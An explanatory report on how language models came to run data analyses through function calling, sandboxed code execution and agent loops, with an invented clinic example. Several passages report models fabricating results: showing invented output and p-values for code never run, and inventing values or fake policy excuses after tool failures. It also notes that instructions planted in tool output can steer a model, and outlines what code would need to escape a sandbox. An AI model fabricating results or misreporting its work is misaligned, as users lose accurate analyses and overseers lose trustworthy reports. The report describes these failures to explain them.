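# Function calling, sandboxed code execution and agentic loops: how language models came to run data analyses

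## What changes when a language model can run code

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It can answer a question or complete a half-written script in Python, the most common programming language in data analysis. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. In early 2023, such models could describe a data analysis quite well, including which groups to compare, which statistical test to use and roughly what the code would look like, but they could not carry it out. Today they routinely open a data file, write code, have it run, read the output and report a result.

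### Text in, text out

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. 100 tokens are about 75 English words. To answer a question, the model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the text, and then the process repeats. A 300-word answer takes about 400 of these rounds.

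A language model cannot open a file or start a program by itself. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the announcement of ChatGPT's first tools, explained that a model on its own can only "emit text", and that acting on the text takes "another process". Today's models are far more capable but have the same limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the two, still describes a model that outputs only text.

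A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a window of 1 million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and up to 128,000 tokens of output for that model. A model learns a great deal of general knowledge in training, but a user's data can affect the answer only if it enters the window.

### The clinic's question

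In an invented example, a clinic has replaced its booking system and wants to know whether the average wait fell. Its file visits.csv is a table with one row for each of 1,200 visits, 600 from before the change and 600 from after. The `period` column holds "before" or "after", and the `wait_min` column holds the wait in minutes.

The manager puts the question to a text-only model and mentions the name of the file. The model can offer a description: average the waits in each group, subtract, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Or it can offer code for the manager to run, perhaps with pandas, a Python library for tables:

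```python
import pandas as pd
visits = pd.read_csv("visits.csv")
print(visits.groupby("period")["wait_time"].mean())
```

This script is sensible, but it will fail because the model has never seen the file and guessed a column name, `wait_time`, that does not exist. The manager, who asked for help because they could not do the analysis themselves, has to install Python, run the script, copy the error message back into the chat and run the corrected version.

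Worse, the model may make up the answer. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, found many cases of this in the public logs of a free chat service. The service ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 and gave them no tools, web access or way to receive files. The researchers used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations that contained Python code, then read the ones it flagged. In 450 conversations, the user appeared to count on an ability the assistant lacked. Of these, 84 involved a request to run code and 85 a request to do a calculation.

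One user pasted in a table and asked for correlations with significance tests. The assistant wrote a suitable script and then listed output for it, including p-values, without running it. Another user gave eleven numbers and asked which of them added up to 389. The assistant again returned a script with an output block, which showed two combinations that summed to 389 but included numbers not on the list. A third user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset at a web address. The assistant's code used columns called Month, Day and Hour, which the file did not have, and when the code crashed the assistant told the user to check the data.

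Only 30.7% of the 450 conversations contained an explicit refusal. The rate was 62.9% when users wanted a picture or some other non-text product, 35.7% when they wanted code run and 25.9% when they wanted calculations. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases such as "I cannot", so they missed softer admissions, and the models are old. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model that can only produce text can fake a number much more easily than a picture.

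### Predicting digits and calculating them

The manager could paste all 1,200 rows into the chat so that the model could see the data. The rows would take up a few tens of thousands of tokens, a small part of a modern context window. But the model would still have to produce the two averages as text.

A calculator adds two numbers by a fixed procedure that gives the same correct result every time, while a language model produces the digits of a sum as it produces words, as likely continuations. The difference hardly shows with short numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of how models add, reports that Meta's small Llama 3 8B got every item right on simple addition and subtraction. The difference becomes clearer with longer numbers. Long addition runs from right to left because each column may pass a carry to the next, but a model writes from left to right, so it must write the leading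 digits before any of the columns that determine them.

In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google had several leading models of 2025 add pairs of random numbers and write just the answer. Each model got 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Without tools, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew. Most of the errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a model shifted one number a few places against the other before adding. Sometimes it got a borderline carry wrong, carrying a one from a column that summed to 9 or failing to carry from a column that summed to 10. These two kinds accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

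The shifts seem to come partly from tokenization. GPT-5 reads long numbers in groups of three digits, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. The carry errors looked independent of one another. If a model errs on each borderline column with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* such columns right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. At an error rate of 1% per column, the probability of getting a sum with 20 borderline columns right is about 82%.

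Without written working, models start to fail at multiplication much sooner. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right that way, but even the leading models can't do five-digit ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications and found that, for some of them, a wrong lower digit usually matched the correct one in being odd or even. Such a model might write 4 instead of 8, but seldom 5. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these models represent whether a digit is odd or even separately from its value, and more reliably.

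A model can do arithmetic far better if it writes out the intermediate steps. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) let ten models reason at length over 220 problems on October 31, 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly, Claude Opus 5.5 216 and Gemini 4 Argon 207. All three got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20 digits, and failed only on sums of numbers with 300 or 1,000 digits. Current models can therefore do arithmetic with numbers of ordinary length, such as waiting times.

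Models that calculate in writing can't guarantee a correct answer. Most of Gemini's errors were replies that ran out of room, which a user would notice, but the errors of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were finished answers that looked just like the correct ones. Mohsenvand also proved that when each step of a calculation can depend on all the steps written before it, no finite set of test problems can certify that the next, longer one will come out right. The clinic's problem is long because each group has 600 numbers, though the numbers themselves are small. One line of code can add up a group in a fraction of a second, while a model that does it in writing has about 600 chances to drop a row or make an arithmetic mistake.

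Bie and colleagues included one model that could run code, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition, and its accuracy stayed high at lengths where the others failed. It occasionally made errors because it skipped the script or copied the script's result wrongly into its answer. The Python interpreter, the program that runs Python code, added correctly, but the model still determined whether to use it and what to tell the user afterwards.

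### From describing an analysis to running it

A tool is a program outside the model that the model can request to have run, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a database. The model itself still only writes text. Other software, called the scaffold, detects requests in that text, runs the tool and puts the result into the context window. In this report, an agent is a model together with its tools and the repeated cycle of using them, or, as Hannah Moran of Anthropic put it, "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

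Four developments turned models that described analyses into agents that run them:

- Function calling gave models a structured way to name a tool and supply its inputs, so that software could act on the request without guessing.
- Sandboxed code execution provided an isolated computing environment in which model-written code could work on real files with limited power to do damage.
- The agent loop fed each result back to the model, which could then correct a mistake or choose the next step.
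- Training on tasks done with tools made models better at using them over many steps.

With all four in place, the manager uploads visits.csv and asks the same question. The model writes the same script with the same bad guess, but this time it receives the error message. It retrieves the list of columns, finds `wait_min`, and runs a corrected script, which prints average waits of 34.0 minutes before the change and 31.5 after. The agent reports that the average wait fell by two and a half minutes.

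### Three questions about the result

Whether the manager should believe the analysis depends on three things that are easy to confuse: whether the code ran, whether the number is right, and whether the conclusion is justified.

A scaffold can log every request and result, and this log is stronger evidence that code ran than the agent's own account. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi, 2026) describes 1,024 test cases in which a model had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.10% of the replies, the model either stated a value that the tool's output could not support or declined with a made-up excuse, such as a policy that did not exist. None of the replies were dishonest when the result carried an explicit error status, but the rate reached 45.3% when the status read "ok" and the value was missing, corrupted or out of date. The problem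 seems to be shrinking, as Anthropic reports that its September 2026 model is less likely than earlier ones to invent inputs or to claim falsely that it has finished a task.

In the clinic's case, the interpreter ran the script correctly, but the result was wrong. Suppose the new booking system records a wait of 0 whenever staff forget to enter when the patient was called in, and that this happened on 60 of the 600 later visits. The other 540 patients waited 35 minutes on average. The script included the zeros, so it calculated an average of 540 × 35 / 600 = 31.5 minutes. Without the zeros, the average had risen from 34 minutes to 35. This is a silent error, meaning that the code finishes without an error message but gives a plausible, wrong result. The agent loop doesn't catch it by itself, because the agent receives no error message to act on. Someone has to look at the data and check why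 60 patients have a wait of 0.

Suppose the agent does look, drops the zeros and reports averages of 34 and 35 minutes, both correct. It still does not follow that the new system made waits longer. If individual waits have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 20 minutes in both periods, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

20 × √(1/600 + 1/540) ≈ 1.2 minutes.

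That is roughly how much two groups of this size would tend to differ by chance, so a one-minute gap is no evidence of a change in either direction. Leaving out the 60 unrecorded visits is also a judgement, because staff may forget to log times mainly on busy days, when waits are long.

Even a much larger gap would not show what caused it. If the clinic hired a second doctor in the month it changed systems, that alone could have shortened waits, and no calculation on visits.csv would reveal this because the file has no staffing column.

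## Function calling: how a model requests an action

A function call is a short structured message in which a model names a tool and gives the inputs it needs, called arguments. Researchers worked out most of the method in three projects before OpenAI made it a product feature in 2023.

### Forerunners

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, and had to reply with one of ten commands, such as a search, a click on a numbered link or a quotation to save as a reference. The software ignored anything else the model wrote. To teach GPT-3 these commands, the researchers collected about 6,000 demonstrations from people using the same browser. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly to train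 a second model that picked the best of up to 64 attempts. Human judges preferred the best version's answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

WebGPT's commands worked only for a browser. In *MRKL Systems*, Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) described a general design in which a neural network, called a router, sends each question to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a language model. They singled out the difficulty of extracting the right arguments from ordinary language. For example, "I lost one ball" calls for a subtraction but contains no digit or minus sign. After training on single-digit sums alone, their system solved every addition problem with numbers of up to nine digits, while GPT-3 without a calculator got only 9.3% of five-digit additions right. But when they trained it on numbers written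 as digits and tested it on numbers written as words, accuracy dropped to 15.6%. The calculator made no mistakes, so every error came from the numbers or the operation the model passed to it.

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) replaced thousands of human demonstrations with a handful of examples for each of five tools. They showed these examples to GPT-J, a fairly small model, and had it insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text. Software ran each call, and a filter kept the ones whose results made the following text easier for the model to predict. For example, a text might report that 400 of 1,400 participants, or 29%, passed a test. A calculator call just before the percentage would return 0.29, making "29" much easier to predict.

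The filter relies on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the tokens that actually come next. For a possible call at position *i* in a text with tokens *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the loss is

L(*z*) = −∑<sub>*j* ≥ *i*</sub> *w*<sub>*j*−*i*</sub> log *p*(*x*<sub>*j*</sub> | *z*, *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*j*−1</sub>),

where *z* is whatever extra text the model sees first. The weights *w* shrink in the proportions 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and are then zero, so only the five tokens right after the call count. The filter keeps a call if

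min[L(no call), L(call without result)] − L(call with result) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the researchers set for each tool. The comparison with a call that lacks its result is there because a question can give away part of its own answer. A call that asked for the length of the Nile, just before a text gave the figure, lowered the loss by 2.08. A pointless division of 85 by 23 raised it slightly. The filter made mistakes, as a useless search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92. It was also wasteful. Raising τ from 0.5 to 2 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

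Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J further on the surviving examples, a step called fine-tuning. The finished model, Toolformer, ended each call with an arrow. The software paused the model there, ran the tool, inserted the result and let the model continue. On ASDiv, a set of school maths problems, Toolformer scored 40.4%, against 14.0% for a version of GPT-3 about 25 times its size. Toolformer could not feed one tool's result into another, because GPT-J had generated the training calls for each tool separately, so the data had no examples of such chains.

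### OpenAI's release of June 2023

OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates*, published on June 13, 2023, announced that developers could describe their own functions in a request to a model. Developers send these requests from their programs through an API, or application programming interface. They wrote the descriptions in JSON Schema, a standard way to specify which names and values a piece of structured text may contain. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a user's message required a function and to fill in the arguments, so adding a tool no longer required a new round of training. For instance, a question about this month's top ten customers could become a call to `get_customers_by_revenue` with a start date, an end date and a limit of 10.

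The model still only writes the request. As the programmer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on the day of the release, "Your code executes the function." A request to delete a file has no effect until the developer's software carries it out, and that software can reject the request or require the user's confirmation first. OpenAI recommended requiring confirmation before a program sends an email or buys something. It also warned that a tool's output could contain instructions that lead the model to take actions the user never wanted.

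### One exchange, message by message

Suppose that the clinic's manager uses a chat program that a developer has connected to visits.csv. The developer has written a function that averages a column of the file for each group of rows. The schema for it, in OpenAI's current format, could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "name": "average_by_group",
  "description": "Averages a column of visits.csv for each group of rows.",
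  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "value_column": {"type": "string", "enum": ["period", "wait_min"]},
      "group_column": {"type": "string", "enum": ["period", "wait_min"]},
      "min_value": {
        "type": ["number", "null"],
        "description": "Leave out rows below this value. Null keeps all rows."
      }
    },
    "required": ["value_column", "group_column", "min_value"],
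    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "strict": true
}
```

`enum` lists the only values an argument may take. The file name is not an argument because the developer's code already has it. OpenAI's current guide, *Function calling*, advises against making the model fill in what the developer already knows.

The chat program sends the model this schema along with the manager's question. The model replies with a call, shown here in slightly simplified form:

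```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_1",
  "name": "average_by_group",
  "arguments": {
    "value_column": "wait_min",
    "group_column": "period",
    "min_value": null
  }
}
```

No program has opened the file yet. The chat program now looks up the function with that name, runs it and gets two averages, 34.0 for "before" and 31.5 for "after". It then sends the model a second request with the schema, the question, the call and a new message containing the averages and the label `call_1`. The earlier material has to be included because the model has no memory of the first request. The model then writes an answer telling the manager that the average wait fell by two and a half minutes. If it had written another call instead, the program would have repeated these steps.

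The company that provides the model may run some tools itself. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the developer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's computers.

### How the schema reaches the model

A model reads only tokens, so the API has to add the schema to the prompt. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows the template. It starts with a statement that the model has access to tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions in JSON Schema and the developer's instructions.

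OpenAI (2025) published the full format for gpt-oss, its models with downloadable weights. Software rewrites each schema in the style of TypeScript, a programming language, and turns the descriptions into comments. The clinic's function would come out roughly like this:

```typescript
// Averages a column of visits.csv for each group of rows.
type average_by_group = (_: {
value_column: "period" | "wait_min",
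group_column: "period" | "wait_min",
// Leave out rows below this value. Null keeps all rows.
min_value: number | null,
}) => any;
```

The format also uses special tokens, which mark structure rather than words. One opens a message, and another separates the message's header from its content. To make a call, gpt-oss writes the function's name in the header as the recipient, then the arguments as JSON, and finally a special token, number 200012 in its vocabulary, that marks the end of a tool call. The software stops generating text at that token, much as Toolformer's software stopped at the arrow. After running the tool, it adds a message with the tool's name as sender and starts a new message for the model to continue. The software also gives back the reasoning the model wrote before the call, so that the model can continue from it.

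The model begins a call the way it begins a sentence, because its training has made those tokens likely at that point. This explains why a model sometimes answers from memory when it should have used a tool, as the version of Gemini in the addition tests occasionally did when it skipped its script. Most APIs let a developer require a call. Anthropic's API does this, on models that support it, by writing the start of the reply so that the model can only complete the call.

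### Blocking calls that break the schema

Early models often broke the schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that gpt-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4, followed complicated schemas less than 40% of the time in the company's tests. Training alone brought a newer model to 93%. OpenAI reached 100% with constrained decoding, which it released on August 6, 2024. Developers turn it on for a function by setting `strict` to true.

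The software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what the text may look like. After every token, it works out which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. If *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *p*(*t*) is the model's original probability for token *t*, the new probability of an allowed token is

*p*′(*t*) = *p*(*t*) / ∑<sub>*s* ∈ *A*</sub> *p*(*s*).

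Suppose the model has written `wait_` as the start of the column name and gives `time` a probability of 0.6, `min` 0.3 and all other continuations a combined 0.1. The schema permits only one column name that starts with `wait_`, so the software removes every continuation except `min`, whose probability rises to 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. The model can no longer make the guess that broke the manager's script in the first version of this example. Strict mode also prevents wrong argument names, which *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a study of tool calling in small models, mentions as a prominent failure on an earlier test of phone assistants.

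OpenAI uses context-free grammars, which can track brackets nested to any depth, something simpler pattern-matching methods generally can't do. The first request with a new schema takes longer, usually by less than ten seconds but sometimes by up to a minute, because the software must first prepare the grammar. A call can remain incomplete if the model reaches its output limit. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, described failures under such constraints as rarer but "more catastrophic", because a model that goes wrong can get stuck repeating technically valid text. OpenAI warns of one such loop in its older JSON mode, which enforces valid JSON but no particular schema. If the model isn't instructed to write JSON, it may produce spaces until it reaches its output limit.

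### Valid in form, wrong in content

Constrained decoding doesn't ensure that an allowed value is the right one. The clinic's call satisfied the schema, but `"min_value": null` kept the 60 visits with a false wait of 0. The grammar also allows `"min_value": 1`, which would have excluded those visits and led to the opposite answer.

The user's request may also omit something that the schema requires. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks about the weather without naming a place. Its larger Opus models will probably reply with a question about the location, but a Sonnet model may write a call for New York. The call is well formed and the weather service will return a real temperature, so neither the call nor the result would show that the location was a guess.

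Better schemas prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic considers detailed descriptions "by far the most important factor in tool performance" and recommends at least three or four sentences for each tool. If the clinic's developer had added to the description that a wait of 0 means a missing entry, the model would have had a reason to exclude the zeros. OpenAI suggests designing arguments so that they can't contradict each other. For example, a light switch function should take a single argument, because separate `on` and `off` arguments could both be set to "true".

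Researchers also build test sets to check whether automatic checkers can recognise a wrong call. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) uses one set of 630 requests, each with a correct call and a wrong one that a real model made. Another set contains 2,334 correct calls for financial queries, each paired with a copy that differs in one argument. A checker that only examined form would pass many of these wrong calls.

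### Several calls in one reply

If the manager wants the averages both with and without the zeros, the model can write two calls in one reply, because neither calculation depends on the other. Each call has its own label, and the chat program can run both at the same time. These parallel calls save a round trip. They don't work when one call needs the result of another, such as when the model must first look up the column names.

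When strict mode launched, it did not cover parallel calls, so a model that made several calls at once could still violate the schemas. OpenAI's current guide mentions this problem only for fine-tuned models. Developers can limit the model to one call per reply.

### A common interface for tools

The clinic's function works in one chat program, and another program would need its own connection to it. With ten programs and twenty tools, developers might have to build 200 connections. To avoid this, Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, in November 2024. Each program and each tool has to support the protocol only once, so developers would need 30 implementations instead of 200 connections.

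Under MCP, whoever offers a tool runs a server for it. The chat program requests a list of the server's tools, receives a name, description and schema for each, and adds them to the prompt. When the model writes a call, the program forwards it to the server and returns the result to the model. The standard is still developing. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a study of tool interfaces for agents, cites a version of the specification from July 28, 2026.

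A model uses an MCP tool like any other, by reading a schema and writing a call. But the tool descriptions and results may now come from strangers, which makes OpenAI's 2023 warning about untrusted text more pressing. In the gpt-oss format, tool messages have the lowest priority when instructions conflict, below developer and user messages. That lowers the risk, but the model has to apply the ranking itself, so it may still follow persuasive instructions in a tool message.

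### What tool descriptions cost

Tool definitions take up space in the context window, and developers pay for them as input. When a request includes a tool, Anthropic's API adds 286 tokens of general instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, on top of the definitions themselves. Including an example of a valid call adds 20 to 50 tokens, or up to 200 if the arguments are complicated. The total is small for one function, but 1,000 tools with definitions of 200 tokens each would take up 200,000 tokens, a fifth of a 1-million-token window, before the user has asked anything.

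A long list also makes it harder for the model to pick the right tool. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, though it calls this a soft limit. For larger collections, both companies offer tool search. The model starts with a search tool and loads only the definitions that match its search.

Results take up space too, so Anthropic advises developers to return only the fields the model needs for its next step. The clinic's function, for example, should return two averages rather than 1,200 rows. For data analysis, a developer can offer a single tool that takes code as its argument instead of a long list of special functions.

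### How well models call functions

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) set out to provide a standard test of function calling. In its simplest questions, the model has one function and must fill in the arguments. Others require it to choose among several functions, write several independent calls or recognise that no function fits. For these questions, software compares the function name and each argument with a list of accepted values, without running the function, so a correctly formatted call with a wrong value fails.

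The fourth version, from July 2025, added tasks that require the model to search the web or use a memory store. These tasks make up 40% of the overall score, and conversations with several turns make up another 30%. The remaining 30% is split equally among single-turn questions from real users ("live"), single-turn questions from the original test ("non-live"), and questions that no function fits.

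LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the leaderboard, lists 56 models with overall scores from 7.2% to 77.5%. These five results come from Berkeley's update of April 12, 2026, and all five models used their built-in function calling:

| Model | Overall | Single-turn (non-live) | Multi-turn | Web search | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.4% | 87.6% | 68.0% | 77.5% | 55.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 69.6% | 88.3% | 58.9% | 82.5% | 54.0% |
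| Kimi K2 | 59.1% | 81.6% | 50.6% | 66.5% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9% | 81.9% | 28.1% | 75.5% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 88.8% | 47.9% | 21.5% | 26.7% |

On the single-turn questions, the five models are within about seven points of each other, and the one with the lowest overall score does best. They differ far more when they have to keep track of a conversation or use stored information. GPT-5.2's 28.1% on conversations contributed only 8.4 of a possible 30 points to its total. The update predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current models may well do better.

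Declining to call a function when none fits is a separate skill. GLM-4.6 was correct on 85.0% of the questions that no function fits. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models, includes a comparison of two older Qwen models on 100 questions from each of five BFCL categories. The two did about equally well when a call was needed. The larger model more often refrained when no call was needed, but the difference was within the margin of error.

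BFCL can score single calls automatically because its answer key lists the acceptable values. Writing a key for the clinic's case would first require deciding whether a wait of 0 is a real wait. If the key required keeping every row, the call with `"min_value": null` would count as correct.

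## Running model-written code in a sandbox

The clinic's function can average a column for each group of rows. If the manager wants medians, a chart or the waits by weekday, a developer has to write another function. A tool that takes code as its argument removes this limit, because the model can write whatever calculation is needed to answer the question. But no person has read the code before it runs, so developers run it in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach and the resources it can use.

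### Programs in place of written calculations

Two research groups published nearly the same idea in November 2022. At the time, researchers usually prompted a model to solve a maths problem by showing it a few solutions worked out in words, so that it would reason and calculate the same way. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) replaced these solutions with short Python programs and left out the final answers. The model, OpenAI's Codex, wrote a similar program for each new problem, and a Python interpreter ran it once to get the answer.

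Writing programs instead of calculating in words raised Codex's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 65.6% to 72.0%. The gain was modest partly because about half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8. Gao and colleagues made a harder version by replacing one number in each problem with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex's score fell to 23.1% when it calculated in words, but only to 61.2% when it wrote programs. In 16 of the 25 problems they checked, Codex's written reasoning was nearly identical before and after the change, so it still had the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

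Most of the benefit of having the model write programs came from running them, rather than from any improvement in its reasoning. Gao and colleagues tested this by having Codex write each program and then predict its output without an interpreter. It solved only 23.2% of the ordinary GSM8K problems that way.

Chen, Ma and colleagues tested a similar method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (2022). Across seven sets of maths and finance questions, writing programs raised Codex's average score from 56.7% to 68.9%. The gain was largest on questions about financial reports, where the numbers are often in the millions. On one such set, FinQA, the score rose from 40.4% to 64.5%.

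The interpreter did not check whether the program was the right one for the question. When Chen and colleagues gave the variables in their examples meaningless names such as `a` and `b`, the GSM8K score dropped from 71.6% to 60.2%. An interpreter treats all names alike, but meaningful ones apparently helped the model keep track of what each number stood for. The researchers also read 198 answers that had been marked wrong, all to questions about tables and text in financial reports. In 47% of them the program used a wrong value, in 33% it did the wrong calculation, and in 15% it did both. The remaining 5% were actually correct. A program with the wrong revenue figure usually runs without an error message, so many of these mistakes were early examples of silent errors.

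Chen and colleagues recognised that a model might write code that deletes files. They let the code import only a fixed set of Python modules, which was enough for maths problems but, as they acknowledged, might be too restrictive for other tasks. A sandbox instead lets the code use most of Python, including commands that delete files, but gives it access only to the files inside the sandbox.

### Code Interpreter and its successors

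OpenAI brought this method to ordinary users with Code Interpreter, which it announced for ChatGPT on March 23, 2023. Code Interpreter gave the model a Python interpreter in a sandbox without internet access, and users could upload files and download the results. OpenAI compared it to "a very eager junior programmer" and listed data analysis among its main uses. The first users came from a waiting list. On July 6, 2023, OpenAI announced that all ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get access over the following week, as Search Engine Journal reported.

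For data analysis, uploading files mattered as much as running code. Gao and colleagues' programs contained every number they needed, because each problem stated them. With Code Interpreter, the model could write code to read an uploaded table far too long for its context window. According to Latent Space, a technology newsletter, Code Interpreter accepted files of up to 100 MB and came with more than 330 libraries, including pandas.

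The large AI companies now sell similar tools to developers. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a Linux environment in which Claude can run Python and Bash, a language for operating a computer through typed commands. The environment includes pandas and common statistics libraries. Google Cloud's *Code execution* describes a version for Gemini that runs Python and lets the model improve its code using the results. In all these products, the model normally determines whether to run code. Anthropic notes that Claude usually does simple sums without running code, and suggests adding a request such as "run code to verify this" in borderline cases.

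### One execution from start to finish

Suppose the manager runs a second clinic, which changed to a different booking system. Its file, clinic2.csv, has the same two columns as visits.csv and also covers 600 visits before the change and 600 after. The manager uploads it to a chat program that uses Anthropic's tool, asks whether the average wait fell, and mentions that the first clinic's file contained false zeros.

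The chat program sends the file to Anthropic's servers and receives an ID for it. It then sends the question, the file's ID and the name of the code tool. Anthropic's software sets up a new sandbox and copies clinic2.csv into it before the model writes anything. The model writes this script and saves it in the sandbox as `waits.py`:

```python
import pandas as pd
visits = pd.read_csv("clinic2.csv")
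visits = visits[visits["wait_min"] > 0]
print(visits.groupby("period")["wait_min"].agg(["count", "mean"]).round(1))
```

The model then makes a second function call, with the command `python waits.py` as its argument. The sandbox's operating system starts a new process, which is a running program with its own memory. Python reads the script, loads the table, prints the result and stops. Software in the sandbox collects three things: the printed output (`stdout`), any error text (`stderr`) and a return code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. The model receives them in roughly this form:

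```json
{
  "stdout": "        count  mean\nperiod\nafter     600  57.2\nbefore    600  42.0",
  "stderr": "",
  "return_code": 0
}
```

The agent reports that the average wait rose from 42.0 to 57.2 minutes, but the second average is badly wrong. The script worked as intended and ran without an error. It found no zeros to remove, so both counts are still 600. Nothing in the result shows that the average is wrong, and finding the cause takes another look at the file.

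If the script had used a nonexistent column name, `stderr` would have contained a message naming the missing column, and the return code would have been 1. The model could then have corrected the script. A return code of 0 does not prove that the script succeeded, though. If the model writes `python waits.py | head -5` to see only the first five lines of output, Bash normally returns the code of `head`, which can be 0 even if Python crashed.

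Everything a script prints takes up space in the model's context window, so long output often has to be shortened. Many scaffolds automatically keep only the beginning, or the beginning and the end. By default, pandas also prints only the first five and last five rows of a table with more than 60 rows. A model that prints a table of 1,200 visits therefore receives only ten of them and will miss an odd value in the middle.

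To return charts and other files, Anthropic's software gives each command an empty output folder and makes the folder's contents available for download when the command ends. Files saved anywhere else stay in the sandbox. The model does not receive the list of captured files, so it can tell the user that a chart is ready even if it saved the chart in the wrong place. Anthropic recommends having the model list the folder's contents in the same command that saves the chart.

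### Sessions that keep their variables

The original Code Interpreter kept one Python session open for the whole conversation, up to a time limit. A table loaded by the model's first piece of code was still in memory for the next. This is convenient when loading takes several minutes, and many analysts work in a similar way in notebooks, which are documents that mix code with its results.

A session makes an analysis harder to repeat, because a result can depend on everything that ran earlier. Suppose a file records waiting times in seconds. The model writes code that divides the column by 60 and then draws a chart, but the chart command fails. The model fixes that command and reruns all the code, which divides the column by 60 again. A 30-minute wait is now recorded as half a minute, and no error message appears. Someone who later runs the final code once on the original file will get a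 different answer.

The second clinic's script ran in a fresh process instead. It had to load the file itself, and its variables disappeared when it ended. Running `waits.py` again will give the same two averages, and a colleague can see every step in four lines. But each new script has to repeat the loading and cleaning, unless an earlier script saved a cleaned copy. In that case, the result also depends on the copy, so a colleague needs both scripts. Even in a fresh process, random sampling and different library versions can change the result.

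Anthropic's code execution tool creates a new sandbox for each request unless the developer's program sends the ID of an earlier one, which still contains its files. Newer versions of the tool can also keep Python variables. Anthropic's sandboxes expire 30 days after creation. OpenAI deletes a sandbox's data after 20 minutes without use and tells developers to keep anything they need on their own systems. To repeat an analysis later, a person therefore needs the original data and the complete code, and preferably a list of library versions.

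Some agents can run code in two places, such as Anthropic's sandbox and the user's own computer. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if files and variables in one were available in the other. If each has a different version of clinic2.csv, a script could use the older one without raising an error.

### What separates the code from the host

Several customers' sandboxes may run on one physical computer, called the host. The most important part for security is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and network connections. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The three common types of sandbox differ in which kernel handles these calls.

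| Type | What handles the code's system calls | What the code would need to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's own kernel | A flaw in the host's kernel or a mistake in the container's settings |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program | A flaw in the substitute, and usually another in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | A separate kernel inside a small virtual machine | A flaw in the software or hardware that runs the virtual machine |

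A container is a group of ordinary processes with a restricted view of the computer. The Linux kernel shows them only their own files and processes, limits how much memory and processor time they can use, and can refuse certain system calls. Containers start quickly and add little overhead, but all containers on a host share its kernel, so a serious flaw there could give code in one container access to the others.

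Google's gVisor adds a layer between the program and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and passes a much smaller set of requests to the host. This slows programs that make many system calls, for example by opening thousands of small files, but has little effect on a long calculation on a table already in memory, which makes few system calls.

A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and the host's processor helps enforce the boundary between the virtual machine and the host. Ordinary virtual machines can be slow to start and need a lot of memory, so engineers built microVMs, such as Amazon's Firecracker, which leave out most of the virtual devices and start in a fraction of a second. Code that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to get past this boundary to reach the host.

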